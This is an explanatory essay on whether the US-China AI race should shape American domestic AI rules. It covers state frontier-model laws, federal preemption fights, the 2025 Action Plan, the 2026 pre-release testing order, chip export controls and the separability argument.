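# The US-China AI race and the setting of domestic rules for AI

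## The contest, its possible prizes and the domestic rules in question

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow. American politicians, officials and executives often describe this rivalry as a race that one country will win and the other will lose. President Donald Trump said on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (*Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

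This description can be called race framing. People who adopt it often conclude that American rules that slow the country's companies help China and should therefore be few and light. That conclusion links foreign competition to domestic norm-setting, which means making laws, official policies, contract terms and shared expectations about how people build and use AI within a country. Whether the two should be linked depends a good deal on what "winning" means and which rules a speaker has in mind, and American debate is vague about both.

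### What the race could be for

One possible prize is being first to build AI that matches or surpasses humans at most intellectual work. Researchers call the human-level version artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the version far beyond it superintelligence. The United States is ahead in this contest. Chan's April testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. Chan added that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the race depended only on AGI and compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. But companies do not always choose the most capable model. Airbnb, an American company that could use any American model, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and Airbnb's chief executive has described Qwen as fast, capable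 and inexpensive.

A country might instead aim to be the quickest at adoption, the spread of AI use through its economy, government or army. The gains would come from factories, hospitals and offices that work better, whoever invented the underlying model. A country can lead in inventing a technology without leading in its adoption, as with humanoid robots. According to The Straits Times, US firms made many of the biggest advances in robotics, but Chinese firms are now ahead in putting the robots into widespread commercial use. One Chinese maker, Unitree, said it built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. The leader in adoption also differs by industry. In self-driving cars, Chan notes that industry observers widely regard two American systems, Google's Waymo and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as the world leaders.

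A third prize is to have the rest of the world run on one's own chips and models, as much of it already runs on American operating systems and cloud services. Chinese companies have pursued this largely through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and developers have built more derivative models on them. Downloads don't measure how much a model is used, however, and American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, earn far more from theirs. American chips remain well ahead of Chinese ones chip for chip. Even inside China, domestic chips made up only about 41 per cent of the AI chip market in 2025, though their share has risen steeply since the years before 2023, when Nvidia alone held 90 per cent or more.

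The last possible prize is military advantage, through better intelligence analysis, faster planning, and more capable autonomous weapons and cyber operations. No public measure shows who leads, and China keeps its military programmes very secret, but outsiders can see that each country depends on the other's supplies. The Straits Times reports that at least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, which suggests that they lack something American forces can buy at home. China, meanwhile, controls roughly 80 per cent of several layers of the hardware supply chain for humanoid robots, including rare-earth magnets. American procurement rules due in January 2027 will forbid defence contractors to source a range of materials from China, to encourage production elsewhere.

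A single decision can advance one of these aims and set back another. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Such sales are a gain for someone who wants the world to run on American chips, but they give compute to competitors of the American laboratories that someone else wants to reach AGI first. Both people could say they were trying to win, so a warning that some rule would "lose the race" means little until the speaker says which race is at stake.

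### Three kinds of domestic rule

Rules for companies that build and release AI models can require tests before release, published safety plans, outside audits and accident reports, or make developers pay for the harm their models do. Most recent American proposals aim at rare but very large harms. A House discussion draft of June 2026 defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a liability bill from Senators Josh Hawley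 and Chris Murphy that would open developers and operators to lawsuits when their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hack into someone's computers.

Rules for users and products apply downstream of the developer, for example to an employer that screens job applicants with AI or a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers. State legislatures have been most active here. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) mentions state bills on algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), along with a Connecticut measure on AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people. Such rules cover thousands of businesses that have never trained a model, whereas developer rules, as legislators now draft them, cover only a handful of companies.

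Limits on the state's own use of AI differ from other rules because they restrain the government itself. Congress can write them into law. The defence act it passed in December 2025 contains provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Limits can also come through contract terms or pressure on suppliers. The L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in the first half of 2026 after the company questioned how the military was using its AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats wrote to 12 technology contractors of the Department of Homeland Security, asking how the department uses their products and warning of a widening surveillance apparatus.

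A rule may affect one prize but not the others. Mandatory testing could delay a frontier model, so it matters to anyone who cares about reaching AGI first. A rule on AI in hiring might slow adoption without affecting the laboratories. Limits on military use directly affect military advantage. A ban on sexual deepfakes has no obvious bearing on any contest with China. Over the past two years, American officials have made some of these distinctions in practice, but they rarely make them when speaking about the race in general.

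### Federal and state rule-making since 2025

Both Congress and the states can make law on AI, but federal law prevails where the two conflict. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law preemption. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so the states have written most of the rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

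Republicans first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

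Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 opens by tying American leadership in AI to national security and to "dominance across many domains" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) write in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump presented a single national framework as necessary to keep pace with China. His adviser David Sacks said at the same time that the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone. Governors of both parties objected. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He had a good deal of support on the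 narrow legal point, since an order can direct federal agencies to sue or withhold money, but the power to override state statutes lies with Congress.

The state laws that matter most for frontier models come from three states led by Democrats. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York the RAISE Act that December; Illinois followed with SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes their requirements. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which only very large training runs exceed. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who disclose safety concerns. New York's law imposes similar disclosure and reporting duties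 and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the approach "reverse federalism" because if enough states adopt matching laws, a national standard exists before Congress has acted.

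In 2026 the administration kept pressing states, including Republican ones. In February it wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In March the White House published a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law on AI with a lighter one centered on notifying the people affected, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, voted to seek comment on a policy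 statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC responded that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026 the administration issued an order encouraging developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. Later in the year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vowed to slow his company's work on its most advanced models to understand their risks better, and OpenAI and other American competitors pledged similar measures, The Straits Times reports. Trump rejected Amodei's call for new guardrails and dismissed his warnings of an existential threat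 as "a hoax". Voluntary pledges like these are also domestic norms, in the sense of shared expectations, but they come from companies rather than a legislature.

### The midterm elections and the position in December 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and took six more governorships. AI was a visible issue in the campaign. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other reports of the same poll give the subject as "AI and data centers". Three quarters of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. Most voters also think that AI does more harm than good, according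 to a separate exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The published figures, including the 56 per cent, make it harder to claim that the public wants the industry left alone, but they are easy to overinterpret. Candidates campaigned on electricity bills, lost jobs and noise, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on audits of frontier models. The figures also do not show whether voters would accept slower American progress in return for stricter rules.

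The House preemption draft of June 2026, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none had reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December.

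The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits from frontier developers, and would bar states from adding new obligations of their own in those areas. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would replace this bar with a federal minimum, overriding state laws that are less protective and preserving those that are more so. Illinois, for example, could then keep a stricter audit rule, which the original bar would not allow. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November. Industry representatives still want one standard for all fifty states, and at a debate on 1 December the head of CCIA, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent requirements burden small firms most. Fiefia, on the same panel, responded to the idea of a temporary freeze that "three years is a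 lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state AI laws, and the leading bill may end up protecting the stricter ones. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have advanced further in Congress. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the defence bill. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and President Trump can still veto what it passes, so the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

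Supporters of regulation use the language of the race too. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that his bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and also "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". People who agree that America should lead can therefore still disagree about domestic rules. Some people hold that these rules must give way to the contest, and others that a lead is valuable because it gives time for caution. Still others deny that there is a race to win. The separability claim opposes the first view, holding that the need to compete with China does not settle which AI rules a country should adopt at home.

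## The case that domestic rules must give way to the race

People who want American AI rules to yield to competition with China seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Their speeches, official documents and essays between them supply five premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings large and lasting power.
2. China is close behind and trying to pass.
3. Rules slow the country that adopts them.
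4. China will not slow down in the same way.
5. Losing would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

If all five are true, the United States should adopt few AI rules and keep them light for as long as the contest lasts. The premises depend on one another. A few weeks' delay would matter little if China were ten years behind, and a rule that slowed both countries equally would not change the American lead. Almost any rule causes some delay, so the argument also depends on the delay being long enough to change who wins.

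### The premises in their holders' words

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broadly in wealth and military strength. The further claim that this power would last usually rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of race framing, this idea became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was near and would arrive suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

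Since 2017, Americans have cited a Chinese State Council plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 as evidence of China's intentions. To show how close China is, they point to DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out on the day Trump returned to office in January 2025. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive". *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reports that in December 2025 China passed the United States in papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, counting by the first author's institution. Five years earlier the United States had led by nearly five to one. Papers are an indirect measure, though, and the size of the gap between the two countries' models is disputed.

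The best-known warning about the harm rules could do came from Vice President JD Vance, who said at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* reports. He also said that onerous rules would unfairly benefit incumbents, presumably because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a new one can't. This claim concerns competition within the United States, but it matters to the race if the next breakthrough is likely to come from a small firm. How much rules actually slow companies down is an empirical question that statements like these do little to answer.

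Sacks put the point about China's behaviour most directly when he said that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Critics probably attack this premise more confidently than any other, because China does regulate AI. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls its rules the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. A defender can answer that Beijing wrote those rules largely to control political speech and would drop any that threatened its position, though nobody can yet check that prediction about China's leaders.

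The last premise is a value judgement. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, makes the same point by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company, not OpenAI, had unveiled a powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Most American readers would find that alarming, and he wants them to remember the feeling when they consider new rules.

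The argument can hold even if defeat is unlikely. Suppose a rule would raise the chance of losing by one percentage point, and losing would be a thousand times as bad as the harm the rule would certainly prevent. The rule's expected harm is then ten times its benefit. But this reasoning works only if the harm prevented is small compared with defeat, which is plausible for a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly but much less plausible for the catastrophes that frontier safety rules address. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*. If there is any chance he is right, a very large loss is possible with or without the rule, and the calculation could favor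 either choice.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, combined several of these premises that month, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. On CNN on 13 September he said that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", apparently meaning overtake, and that regulation could "smother American innovation". But he did not object to the companies slowing down voluntarily, saying "If they want to slow that down, that's fine" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). This is hard to reconcile with his argument, since China would gain as much from a voluntary delay as from a compulsory one of the same length. Perhaps the best defence is that a company can resume work as soon as it sees a rival catching up, whereas Congress may take years to repeal a law.

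Two weeks later Johnson extended his objection from a moratorium to rules in general. The country should not "hyper regulate", he said, "because we'll lose the race to China". Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* relays the remark from Newsweek and describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey from the same month, in which 55 per cent of Americans supported slowing AI development. Respondents also put safe and responsible development well ahead of global competitiveness. Many voters evidently weigh the dangers of unsafe AI and of losing the race differently from Johnson, though a survey can't show which danger is greater.

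### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Action Plan was the Trump administration's fullest attempt to turn the argument into policy. Its three signatories were Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Its introduction opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares the contest to the space race. Rubio said in the accompanying White House (2025) announcement that winning was "non-negotiable".

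Most of the plan concerns matters such as power plants, chip factories, worker training and scientific data. It also told the Office of Management and Budget to work with every federal agency to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. Agencies with AI funds were to consider a state's "regulatory climate" before awarding money. The Federal Trade Commission was to review all investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

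The plan is less hostile to regulation than its title, *Winning the Race*, suggests, and it evidently treats some binding rules as compatible with winning. It says that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, a position in tension with the task force Trump created five months later to challenge state laws in court. It recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks. It would also require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement rather than voluntary promises.

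The plan's passage on adoption says that large organisations in fields such as healthcare take up AI slowly because of distrust, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". It therefore attributes slow adoption to both too many rules and too few. If a hospital hesitates to buy an AI system because nobody has established what counts as safe, a clear standard could speed up adoption. Such a standard would be an exception to the premise that rules slow the country that adopts them.

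### Two versions with opposite policies on chips

Aschenbrenner and Sacks both want the United States to win, but they define winning differently. Aschenbrenner fears that China will reach superhuman AI first. He considers AI a decisive strategic technology, expects the Chinese Communist Party to eventually "[wake] up to AGI", and thinks the United States should spend on the order of a trillion dollars on compute and energy to stay ahead. If the first country to build superhuman AI gains irreversible power, a lead of a few months could determine which country holds it.

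People who share that premise have generally concluded that the United States should keep advanced chips away from China. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer reports that officials did so partly out of concern that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter controls for similar reasons. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming democracies.

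Sacks defines victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", from chips to models and applications. On this view, customers who build on American products tend to stay with them, so selling to them now brings lasting influence. Sacks would therefore rather see Chinese developers use American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees and calls export controls "misguided". Some who hold this view also doubt that superhuman AI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

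| | Reaching superhuman AI first | Running the world on American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with | Aschenbrenner | Sacks |
| Why the lead would last | The first system gives its owner overwhelming power | Customers and standards are hard to dislodge |
| Chip sales to China | Restrict them, because they shorten the lead | Allow them, because they keep China dependent |
| Domestic rules most likely to seem harmful | Those that delay training or releasing frontier models | Those that discourage businesses from buying and using AI |

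The Action Plan borrows from both. The text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a programme to export complete packages of American AI to allies and a call for stronger controls to deny advanced compute to "foreign adversaries". One can hold both positions by treating allies and adversaries differently, but China would still not get the chips. Trump's later approval of H200 sales to China was closer to Sacks's reasoning than to the plan Sacks had signed.

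The two versions also lead to different domestic priorities. Someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence should want strict security rules for American laboratories, even burdensome ones, because a stolen model would eliminate the American lead. Those who want to sell the American AI stack abroad may care little about a month's delay to one frontier model but a great deal about whether foreign buyers trust the product.

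### The objection to fifty different laws

A narrower argument is that the country needs AI rules but should not let each state write its own. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, has said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow innovation and let China "surge ahead".

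The Stanford Review article accepts that AI could be dangerous, citing teenage suicides linked to chatbots and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But it argues that because states compete for investment, some will cut protections to attract companies, while others will use regulation to extract favours from companies that can't leave. Its example is a hypothetical law against storing private data in Northern Virginia, where much of America's cloud computing is housed in buildings that can't be moved. The article contrasts this with China, which gives its industry a single strategic direction.

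This argument has some merit, because a company that sells one model everywhere may have to satisfy the strictest state on every point, and may be unable to comply at all where two states impose contradictory duties. The burden depends on how much the laws differ. The California, New York and Illinois laws for frontier developers already overlap a good deal, but a firm selling hiring software in dozens of states could face a much greater burden.

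The argument supports a single rulebook, however strict that rulebook is. A federal law that included Illinois's annual audits would end the patchwork as completely as one with no audits. It would also address one of the Stanford author's worries, that states will compete with each other by weakening their safeguards. Someone who wants uniformity for the sake of the race but rejects every uniform law with demanding duties must be relying on the broader five-premise argument.

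### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

In May 2026 the race argument stopped an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that would not have forced companies to do anything. New models with extraordinary hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had made the subject urgent. Under the White House's draft, developers could volunteer to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials could test them and help protect banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already on their way to Washington.

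Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the Washington Post and Politico, says they warned him that the review could slow AI development. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

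Accounts differ on why the signing was postponed. Musk denied having killed the order, as the headline of The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) indicates. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several invited chief executives could not attend. One of Axios's sources said the reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some in the industry also asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding security flaws, and whether the review would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. OpenAI, however, supported the order, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

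Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The main change was to cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts the 30 days back from the point at which a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", not from public release, as news reports often suggest. The developer and the government choose these partners together for early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure, and the public might get the model later. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough for the scheme. The order states that nothing in the section covering the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval.

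Lennett calls the two versions of the order "nearly identical" in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, judged that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

If the American lead is only several months, a 90-day wait before every major release would use up a large part of it and a 30-day wait much less, which is a respectable argument for the shorter window. But participation was voluntary, and a company that took part could presumably have continued developing its next model while officials tested the current one. The leading developers already submitted models for voluntary government testing. The industry's more serious worry was that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and Cooksey thought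 the signed order left this fear in place. Trump's stated reason therefore fits a possible compulsory rule better than the voluntary one he was considering.

### Whether the companies' motives matter

Technology companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing, which a press photographer captured, included a reply in case senators proposed breaking up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how the same reasoning then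 spread to other subjects. In 2021 the trade group CCIA argued that a set of antitrust bills would threaten national security. Twelve former security officials sent Congress a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill.

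By 2024, opponents of AI safety rules were citing competition with China. California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 the American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates favourable to the industry and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, Transformer reports, and cited the race as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

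Critics infer that the race is a pretext because companies have cited it to oppose privacy law, antitrust law, copyright and safety testing, all of which cost technology companies money but otherwise have little in common.

An argument can be right even if the people making it profit from it, just as a vaccine can work even though its maker profits from saying so. Many people who worry about China have no commercial interest in the matter, and Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Critics' motives can be questioned too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy of restricting chips. Nobody should dismiss Transformer's history because of its funding, or Andreessen's argument because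 of his motives.

A speaker's motive matters when the listener has to take a claim on trust. Outsiders can test Chinese models and read Chinese laws, but they find it much harder to learn how many weeks a safety test adds to a model's release, because the people who know work for the companies that would have to run the test. If such a company tells a legislator that a bill would give China the lead, the legislator can reasonably ask for a release schedule showing the delay.

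## The case that competition and domestic rules are separate questions

The separability claim is that the need to compete with China does not settle which AI rules a country should adopt at home. Trump told technology executives in September 2026 that AI would have either "a winner" or "a loser" and that he wanted to keep America ahead, according to McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). A legislator could agree with him and still need other grounds for deciding how to vote on a bill about chatbots for children. The claim does not imply that any particular rule is good or that the race is imaginary. Most of the Americans who make it think there is a race and want to win it.

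### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that competition is irrelevant to domestic rules. A legislator who holds this view should reach the same verdict on a bill whether China is ten years behind the United States or level with it. The weak form is that a rule's effect on competition is one drawback, usually a small one, which the legislator should weigh with the others.

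Let *B* be the harm a rule prevents, *C* its ordinary costs such as paperwork, *D* the months of lead it uses up, and *v* the value of each month. Under the weak form, a rule is worth adopting when *B* > *C* + *vD*. The strong form leaves out *vD*. The race argument depends on *v* being so high that *vD* exceeds *B* for almost any rule that causes delay. *D* can be negative, for instance when a rule makes models harder to steal. When *B* and *C* are nearly equal, even a small *vD* can determine whether the rule is worth adopting.

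Politicians of both parties now say something close to the weak form. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (Deseret News, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). Fifteen months earlier, he had expected some freeze on state AI rules to survive in the budget bill (Axios, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants American frontier AI to be "the best in the world" and points out that the country already regulates nuclear weapons and aircraft (Gioino, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, 2026). Sheehan writes that "AI competition and regulation are not incompatible".

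These statements do not all mean the same thing. Sheehan's could be true even if every rule slowed the country somewhat, since the country could still win the race. Thune's promise of no harm at all could be true only of some rules.

### Different subjects

Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, comes closest to the strong form, at least for products. He told a Washington audience in February 2026 that developing a model to compete with China was one thing, but that he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He also said that using AI for human benefit while regulating it was not "a contradiction" (Route Fifty, *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI*, 2026). He had made the same distinction in December 2025, when he said that government should not tell companies how to develop AI but must protect children (Cabrera, *‘States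 must act’*, 2025).

He reasons that the two questions call for different evidence. How to deal with a rival state depends on what that state wants, what it can do and how it would react. Whether a company may sell a companion chatbot to a twelve-year-old depends on how children form attachments and what parents can supervise. That answer would be the same whether China had just released a strong model or had no AI industry.

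Separate subjects can still affect each other. A government at war may ration the petrol families use for holidays because the army needs it. But because the subjects are separate, the burden of proof falls on whoever says that a domestic rule would hurt the US in the race with China. In the Utah dispute over Doug Fiefia's bill, the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked (KUER, *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). The bill also covered catastrophic risks from large developers, so there could have been a real connection to national security, but legislators can't weigh a connection that nobody describes.

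### Better instruments

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has described a "dual mandate" of winning the race while dealing with security challenges, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Economists' standard approach to governments with more than one goal comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who treated the aims of policy as given and the means as the unknowns. Under the rule named after him, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

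Central banks are the usual example. In the model in *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, a central bank that uses one monetary policy rule to pursue both inflation and employment targets generally misses both.

In AI policy, suppose the government cares about the lead *L* and some domestic harm *H*. It has export controls of strictness *e* and a product rule of strictness *r*:

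*L* = *L*₀ + *ae* − *br*

*H* = *H*₀ − *dr*

Here *L*₀ and *H*₀ are the values with neither policy in place, and *a*, *b* and *d* are positive numbers that measure how strong the policies' effects are. With the product rule alone, the government can reduce the harm only by giving up some lead. If it also uses export controls, it can choose *r* to bring the harm down to a tolerable level, then choose *e* to restore the lead it wants. If *b* is small, the government needs to tighten export controls only slightly to offset the product rule's effect on the lead.

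An instrument may affect several goals at once, as the product rule does here, although people often summarise Tinbergen's rule as "one instrument for each goal". The method fails when the stronger instrument has reached its limit or a government refuses to use it.

The United States has several policy tools that affect its lead over China more directly than product rules do, and chip export controls are the best documented. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), an essay by a blogger who takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, about 10 times as much if it continued at its usual rate, and roughly twice as much if Washington allowed sales of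 advanced chips to China. These forecasts depended on how many chips China would obtain, but the difference between ten times and twice is far larger than any plausible effect of a reporting rule. Alexander adds that the agency responsible for stopping the smuggling has only about $50 million a year to do it.

Laboratory security is another policy tool, because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters gains at once what took the developer months. Energy policy affects how fast companies can use the chips they buy. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, lists delays in getting gas turbines, local permits and grid connections among those that slow AI. Immigration policy affects the supply of researchers. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that over half of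 China's best AI undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school. He said more than 90 per cent of Chinese undergraduates who take a doctorate there stay afterwards. The United States could lose many of those people if its visa rules changed.

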